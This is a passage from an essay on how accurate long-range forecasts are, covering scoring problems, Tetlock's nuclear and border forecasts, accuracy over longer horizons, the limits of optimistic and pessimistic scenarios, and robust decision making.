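| A billion users by 1991 | Wrong by about 14 years |
| One central facility that serves everybody | Wrong, since people search many separate computers |
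| Progress in the predicted direction | Correct |

None of these readings is absurd, so a judge who likes the forecaster can honestly choose a generous one. A judge who allows partial credit can give half marks instead of choosing.

Luu's assessment of the predictions that software engineer Steve Yegge published in 2004 shows how much this can affect the score for a whole list. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 (50 per cent) for the predictions as written, but thought the score would be 7 or 8 (78 or 89 per cent) if Yegge received credit for being right about the general direction.

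Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to score. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5 per cent. Most people would call that a near miss, but a study that Muehlhauser commissioned marked it wrong. The study treated it as a prediction of when employment would first reach 55.2 per cent, which happened in about 1985, five years early. The study allowed an error of 30 per cent of the horizon, or 3.6 years for a 12-year forecast.

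Another forecast, made in 1975, described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the study marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years. The study collected more than 400 long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from its results.

### Why so few forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser wanted to learn how far long-range forecasts could be trusted, but concluded that he could learn little from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague, and others were precise but hard to check. One, from 1967, gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but his two sources for the actual figure disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time had been overconfident. As far as he could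 find, even the people who ran the most prominent studies never went back to check them, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

The missing comparison is perhaps the worst problem. Anyone can be right most of the time by predicting things that are almost certain, such as the sun rising tomorrow. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against people who expected something drastic. This takes good judgement about which bets to accept, but it is weak evidence of whether he could foresee a large change. He also only narrowly won his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, as Britain left on the last day of that month.

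We can't tell whether 45 or 76 per cent is impressive without knowing how an ordinary well-informed person would have done on the same questions, and nobody asked such people in 1967 or in the 1990s. Some forecasts can be compared with chance. Kott and Perconti describe a study from 1981 in which forecasters sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen by 2011 and nine that would not. The forecasters were right about 13, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result probably reflects some skill, though 18 questions are too few to measure how much.

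### Experts' probabilities over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking clear questions with dates, collecting probabilities and comparing them with a base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change.

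Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

Specialists in nuclear weapons were good at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that did and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Well-educated people from other fields gave 52 and 13 per cent. When specialists gave a country a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. Specialists in border disputes, however, were no better than anyone else at predicting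 changes to borders.

The nuclear specialists were also well calibrated, which means that events happened about as often as their probabilities implied, with an average gap of only about 4 or 5 percentage points. But the questions made this easier, because about 65 per cent of all the forecasts in the study were zero, which was usually right, since most countries don't acquire nuclear weapons. All the evidence that specialists could recognise future nuclear powers comes from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

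Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a chance, and they attributed whatever skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their study is still better evidence of forecasting skill than a percentage of correct predictions, because the specialists beat both a base rate and other educated people.

The forecasters had more trouble judging how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Forecasters who had given at least 10 per cent for the first five years mostly raised their later estimates by less than this calculation implies. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced the errors, especially at 25 years.

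### When more information makes forecasts worse

Specialists' knowledge improved their forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and extra data can also help less than expected. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tested whether extra data helps, using about 1.74 million records of electronic components. They followed 204 capabilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, and tried to predict the years in which the best products would improve by more than about 26 per cent.

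Their simpler model used four indicators of how the best products had improved. The larger one added 20 others, including how many manufacturers were competing and how the rest of the market was changing. For each test year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models only to data from earlier years. Each model made 2,393 predictions in total.

The extra indicators made the predictions worse in 15 of the 19 years. M'Hamdi and Jeong compared pairs of capabilities, one that advanced and one that didn't, and measured the share of pairs in which a model gave the higher probability to the one that advanced. Adding the indicators lowered this share by about 4 percentage points on average. The biggest drop was in 2009, when there were only four advances to predict, but the share still fell on average when that year was excluded.

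The larger model was also badly overconfident. In 40 cases it gave probabilities between 30 and 40 per cent, averaging 34.6 per cent, but only 10 per cent of those capabilities advanced. Across the whole test 11 per cent advanced, so the capabilities with these higher probabilities were no more likely than average to advance. The larger model's Brier score was 0.105, worse than the simpler model's 0.098. Giving every capability an 11 per cent chance would have produced a score slightly under 0.098, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

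One likely reason is that the earliest fits used as few as 55 past cases. With 24 indicators, some will match the past by luck. The test looked only about a year ahead and covered only electronic components, so it can't show how extra indicators would affect a 30-year forecast. But long-range forecasters usually have even fewer past cases, and they can't correct the model every year.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

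Fye and colleagues give the most direct evidence about technology. Of the nine forecast attributes they examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to 10 years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more.

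The rule allows an error of three years for a 10-year forecast and six years for a 20-year forecast, so the long-range forecasts did worse despite having more room for error. Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, so optimism alone does not explain the errors. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in related research for the US Defense Department, forecasts based on quantitative trends predicted timing better than those based on opinion.

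However, distance may not fully explain the drop to 14 per cent. The short-range and long-range forecasts were about different events, and the long-range ones may have been more ambitious. Fye and colleagues also removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their results don't cover forecasts as distant as Masuda's and Toffler's.

The studies of longer horizons report higher scores, as the table shows.

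| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Share correct or average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues: technology | Up to 10 years | Timing within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues: technology | 11–20 years | Timing within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti: military technology | 20–29 years | A working system, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mental health care | 30 years | Sorted correctly into "will" or "won't happen" | 72% |
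| Albright: 1967 list | Up to 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |

Technology is unlikely to become easier to predict after 20 years, so the difference in scores probably arises because it's easier to say that something will exist by a certain date than to say when it will arrive. If a technology forecast for 2020 appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but it could fail Fye and colleagues' test because the technology arrived too early. Comparing scores from different studies therefore can't show how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead.

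Comparing forecasts by the same people about the same countries is safer, and Tetlock's data allow this. Muehlhauser looked up the scores in Tetlock's earlier work, published in 2005 and often cited as showing that experts are close to guessing after five years, and found a smaller decline in accuracy than he had expected. Experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 points for longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16 to 13 per cent.

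The 25-year forecasts show a larger decline, but it is harder to interpret.

| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Nuclear weapons:** base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** specialists and others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| **Borders:** base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' errors more than doubled between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. But more countries had changed by then, which made the questions harder, and the base rate's errors grew too. On borders, the forecasters' errors were about a third smaller than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. The nuclear specialists had no advantage over the base rate at 5 years, when almost nothing had happened, but their errors were about a third as large at 10 years and half as large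 at 25. By this comparison, their forecasts were more useful at 25 years than at 5, even though they were less accurate.

Accuracy therefore probably falls with distance, and hindcasts of technology costs also suggest this. The evidence is reasonably good up to about 20 years and limited beyond that. How fast accuracy falls depends heavily on the subject. Forecasts made in 1967 about computing in 2000 did better than most of Fye and colleagues' short-range forecasts, even allowing for Albright's different rule.

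Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years to estimate accuracy over longer periods. The curve implies that forecasts of border changes would be no better than answering 50 per cent every time after just over 50 years, while forecasts of nuclear weapons would still be better than that after a century. These estimates are themselves extrapolations, from three points to at least twice the longest period anyone has observed.

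## Can an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario serve as a margin of error?

Planners who distrust a single forecast often publish an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of a forecasting textbook, describes a best, middle and worst case as the usual set. An optimistic and a pessimistic scenario lack the most important part of a margin of error, a statement of how often outcomes should fall between them. Scenarios can still be useful for other purposes, such as testing a plan.

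### How people build scenarios

Herman Kahn pioneered scenarios as a formal method early in the Cold War, while studying nuclear deterrence at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By 1967 he and Anthony Wiener were applying the method to the whole world in 2000. They explained how in an essay for *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of the academic journal *Daedalus* published that year.

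They first listed 13 long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, including urbanisation, rising literacy and the growth of scientific knowledge. They then projected figures such as population and national output to 2000. They called the result "surprise-free", meaning that it seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. They also considered evidence beyond past trends. Continuing the existing growth of world population would have given 7.2 billion people in 2000, but they chose 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

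Kahn and Wiener built a "Standard World" around this projection and added eight variations. In some, countries cooperated more closely, while in others they turned inward or fell into disorder. Kahn and Wiener admitted that no course of events 33 years ahead seemed much more likely than another, so they had to make up their predictions to some extent. They also strongly expected many surprises during those 33 years.

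Many planners now use a simpler method, the *scenario-axes technique*. They list the things that could shape the future, choose two that are both important and uncertain, and cross them to get four stories. In 1980, someone planning for an information society might have chosen the cost of access and control of the networks.

| | Control is dispersed | Control is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Access is cheap** | Almost everyone is online, and many communities run their own networks. | Almost everyone is online, but a few companies and governments decide what people can see and record what they do. |
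| **Access is costly** | Universities, clubs and rich households run small networks that most people can't afford to join. | Banks, ministries and large firms have computers, and everyone else is just an entry in their files. |

The planner would then expand each cell into a few pages, describing how the world might get there and what daily life would be like. The first story resembles what Evans expected, which was that cheap computers would weaken autocracies. Burnham's fear of government databases is closest to the last.

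The world of 2026 most resembles the scenario with cheap access and concentrated control, although 2 billion people are still offline. It combines the access that the optimists hoped for with much of the control that the pessimists feared. This is not a midpoint between the best and worst scenarios, and a planner who had written only those two would have missed it.

### Why two stories don't bound the future

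Suppose the planner had thought in 1980 that access had a 70 per cent chance of becoming cheap, that control had a 60 per cent chance of becoming concentrated, and that neither affected the other. The optimistic scenario, cheap access without concentrated control, would have had a 28 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.4). The pessimistic scenario, concentrated control without cheap access, would have had an 18 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.6). Together, the two scenarios would have had only a 46 per cent chance of including the actual outcome. The most likely outcome, at 42 per cent, would have been cheap access with concentrated control.

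Most scenarios come without probabilities that could be checked against outcomes. Even a numerical range doesn't help much if it has no probability. Kahn and Wiener gave a "range of reasonable uncertainty" for American national output in 2000, from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars. The outcome was roughly $2,300 billion, which is inside the range but far below their best estimate, which was near the top of the range. Their forecast is hard to judge without knowing whether they meant the range to be right half the time or nearly always.

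Another difficulty is that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios differ in how good the outcome is, while the two ends of a margin of error differ in size. For example, an optimist might imagine that computers will reduce the working week to 20 hours on full pay. One pessimist might expect most people to find only five hours of work a week, and another might expect employers to demand 60. The bad outcomes are on both sides of the good one, so the optimist's forecast and either pessimist's don't give the upper and lower limits for working hours.

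Two people can even make the same forecast and differ only in tone. At a meeting recorded in the same issue of Daedalus, Daniel Bell told of a sultan who asked a soothsayer about his future. The soothsayer announced the great news that all the sultan's relatives would die before him, and the sultan had him killed. A second soothsayer said the sultan would outlive all his relatives, and the sultan rewarded him.

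Scenarios that look very different can also share an assumption that turns out to be wrong. Kahn and Wiener assumed in every one of their scenarios that the borders of long-established countries would hardly change. By 2000 the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had all broken up. All eight variations missed this, and a ninth would not have helped unless it dropped the assumption. The optimists and pessimists of the information society similarly agreed that computing would get much cheaper. They were right, but their agreement did not show how uncertain the price was. If two writers both assume that prices will fall by 35 per cent a year, comparing their scenarios does not show what happens if prices fall by 20 per cent.

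One outcome can also be good for some people and bad for others, which the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" obscure. Free online advertisements made it easier to sell a second-hand bicycle, but they took away much of the income of local newspapers, and many reporters lost their jobs. Someone selling a bicycle and a reporter could reasonably disagree about whether the optimistic scenario had come true.

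### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Planners add detail to scenarios to make them easier to imagine. Detail also makes a story seem more probable, although each added detail can only lower its probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this effect on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

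One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent in the first group and 0.47 per cent in the second.

The longer story can't be more likely, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Relations might also have been suspended for some other reason, such as a spy scandal. In general, the probability of *A* and *B* together is never greater than the probability of *B* alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

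They found a smaller effect among 245 Canadian students. On average, one group put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent, and another put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that naming a cause raised the estimates. People find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are together, and their higher answer to the easier question raises their estimate for both. Critics of similar experiments have suggested that people misread the shorter option. Someone who sees "suspension" next to "invasion and suspension" may think the first means a suspension without an invasion. But that can hardly explain the results in Istanbul, because each forecaster saw only one version.

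The same effect makes the famous forecasts of the information society more persuasive than they should be. Toffler predicted that many people would work from home, and added that expensive petrol would empty the office towers and that couples who had been at home all day would fill the restaurants. These details make the forecast much easier to believe, but they also make it less likely, because more things have to happen for it to come true. A reader given one vivid story of success and one of disaster will think both likelier than they are, and can easily forget how many other futures are possible.

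### What scenarios are for

Most people who use scenarios professionally would accept these criticisms and reply that they never meant to state a margin of error. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a catalogue of techniques, says the purpose of scenarios is to prepare people for several plausible futures, not just the expected one. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible.

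An unlikely scenario can still be useful for testing a plan. Suppose a hospital in 1980 wants to move its patient records to a computer run by an outside company. In the two scenarios with concentrated control, the company might raise its prices or sell the records. The hospital could protect itself by insisting on the right to take its records elsewhere. If that costs little, it is worth doing even if the chance of trouble is only 10 per cent.

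Scenarios can also present a choice. The preface to Daedalus says its contributors wanted to suggest "alternative futures" for people to choose from more than they wanted to predict. Masuda also meant computopia and the automated state as a choice, so it would be unfair to complain that the outcome did not fall neatly between them. Zacher (2009), in *Information Society Discourse*, argues that countries differ too much in history, politics and wealth to share a single future. He wants people to debate the future of each information society as "multi-optional", and considers every long-term forecast of it uncertain.

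This defence works best for people who have the power to choose, such as members of a parliament that can pass a privacy law. A family can't decide whether a few companies will own the networks. Choosing also requires some forecasting, because anyone who votes for a privacy law to avoid the automated state is predicting that the law will work.

Scenario planning's best-known success, at the oil company Shell, is less impressive than it first appears. Shell began using scenarios in the late 1960s, and its response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 made the method famous. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. But according to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026), Shell had ignored its early scenarios, including one that anticipated the tripling of oil prices. A small group of planners in London had written them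 without involving enough of the company's leaders. Senior managers played a larger part in the later scenarios, which had more influence even though they may have been less farsighted.

### Do scenarios improve judgement?

If scenarios make people notice more possibilities, they should also make them less overconfident, but early experiments gave conflicting results. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as market share after working with scenarios. He thought scenarios counteract one bias with another. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem likelier than it is, so people widen their ranges to include it. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek had psychology students forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate fifty years ahead, and found that those who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who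 did not.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied experts making real decisions. American transport agencies wanted advice on which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The experts gave their recommendations, spent a day working through three or four scenarios, and then answered the same questions again.

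At one port, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 69 per cent of cases, but their average confidence stayed at about 81 per cent. People who were certain at the start were about half as likely as the others to change their answer after working with a single scenario. This is a little discouraging, since overconfident people most need to reconsider.

The scenarios seemed to change the experts' recommendations. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent. Support for a more flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The studies had no control group, so some of the change may have come from a day of discussion with colleagues rather than from the scenarios.

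Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students the past sales of six electronic products and asked them to forecast the next week. The sales varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the sales figures missed it by an average of 17 units, while those who also read a best-case and a worst-case story missed it by 23 or 24.

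Goodwin and colleagues suspect that the students paid attention to whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure. If sales had just risen, the optimistic scenario would have seemed to explain why, and the students would have discounted the pessimistic one. The scenarios did not correct overconfidence either. For the more erratic products, sales had a standard deviation of 25 units, but the students' answers implied one of only 5 or 6, whether or not they had read any scenarios. The experiment directly tested whether an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario give people a better sense of the margin of error, and found that they did not. It is not a fair test of long-range planning, because it looked only one week ahead and the scenarios had no connection to how the sales figures arose.

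Presenting the two scenarios together creates a further problem. In principle, someone estimating sales in the best case should give the same answer whether or not she has also read the worst case. But *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people's estimates changed when they had also seen the opposite scenario.

Scenarios did better when the task was to choose a plan. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend how to manage a fishery, giving some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Together with the results from the transport agencies, this suggests that scenarios are better at making people cautious than at helping them judge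 how uncertain to be. Caution also has drawbacks, and neither study followed the decisions long enough to see whether they turned out well.

### Other ways to plan for a distant future

A probability distribution shows how likely each range of outcomes is, which a pair of scenarios does not. For solar modules in 2050, a forecaster would give the probability of each price range instead of one high and one low price. Someone who knows how much they would lose if the forecast were too high or too low can then decide how much to spend on protection. Estimating the probabilities requires either a long record and a model that will continue to hold, or experts whose probabilities have proved reliable. The method fails when the process behind the trend changes, which is more likely over a long horizon.

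Even a good distribution is of little use if people look only at its middle. The National Academies' report on population forecasts, *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), urged users to work through the whole range, and in some cases to lean towards avoiding the bad outcome instead of following the middle forecast. It praised the US Social Security actuaries, who calculate the system's finances separately for each population projection.

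A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of what will happen if a certain condition is met. For example, a forecaster may not know whether a country will break up its telephone monopoly but may have good evidence that calls will get cheaper if it does. Such forecasts need a reliable link between the condition and the result. When there are many conditions, forecasters can draw them as an influence diagram, a network showing which decisions and uncertain events affect which others.

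Conditional forecasts often fail because people forget the condition. At one of the meetings in Daedalus, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people in 1990. Its organiser had warned that this would be true only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but everybody accepted the number and ignored the condition. The country passed 165 million in the 1950s and had about 249 million people in 1990.

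Forecasters can also make short-term forecasts and revise them often. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price, which serves as the forecast, changes as soon as someone trades on new information. A planner can also imagine a distant future and work backwards to find early signs that the world is heading there. A planner worried in 1980 about concentrated control might have watched how many companies owned the main networks.

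Revising a forecast does not always improve it. In its central forecast from 1980, the United Nations predicted that Canada would have 34.2 million people in 2020. As birth rates stayed low, it lowered the forecast three times, to 31.6 million in 1986. Canada had about 38 million people in 2020, so every revision made the forecast worse. Frequent revision is also useful only if people can change their plans. Bell pointed out that rebuilding American cities takes about 35 years, and a government can't move a half-built railway each time the forecast changes.

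*Robust decision making* starts from the plan instead of the forecast. Its users look for a plan that does tolerably well in many futures, even if not the best in any of them. Suppose a county in 1980 can afford either to build its own computer network or to put terminals in its libraries and teach people to use them. It can also wait. The table gives each plan an invented score out of ten in the four futures described earlier.

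| Plan | Cheap, dispersed | Cheap, concentrated | Costly, dispersed | Costly, concentrated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build a network** | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| **Equip libraries** | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| **Wait** | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

*Regret* is the difference between a plan's score in a given future and the best score available in that future. If access becomes cheap and control dispersed, a county that built a network scores 2 when waiting would have scored 10, so its regret is 8. Equipping the libraries is never the best plan, but its largest regret is 4, so it is the most robust of the three by this measure.

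A county that trusted its probabilities could instead calculate each plan's average score. With the same 60 per cent chance of concentrated control and an 80 per cent chance that access would become cheap, equipping the libraries would come first, with 6.3 points against 5.8 for either of the other plans. But if cheap access were only 50 per cent likely, building a network would win by 7.1 points to 6.2. Few people in 1980 could have said whether the chance was 80 or 50 per cent, which is the main argument for choosing a plan that does not depend on such estimates.

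Analysts use a computer to simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for what the failures have in common. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) call this "scenario discovery" in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. Here, a scenario is a set of futures in which the plan fails to meet its goals. For example, the library plan might fail whenever terminals become obsolete within three years. The county could then change the plan to rent terminals instead of buying them, and run the simulation again.

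This needs a model that can predict how each plan would perform, which is much easier for a reservoir than for a community's use of computers. The people affected also have to agree on what counts as tolerable. Robust decision making can avoid exact probabilities, but analysts still have to decide which futures are too unlikely to consider, and the answer depends on that choice. If the county had been sure that access would become cheap, it could have ignored the last two futures in the table. Waiting would then have had the smallest maximum regret, at 2, compared with 3 for the libraries.
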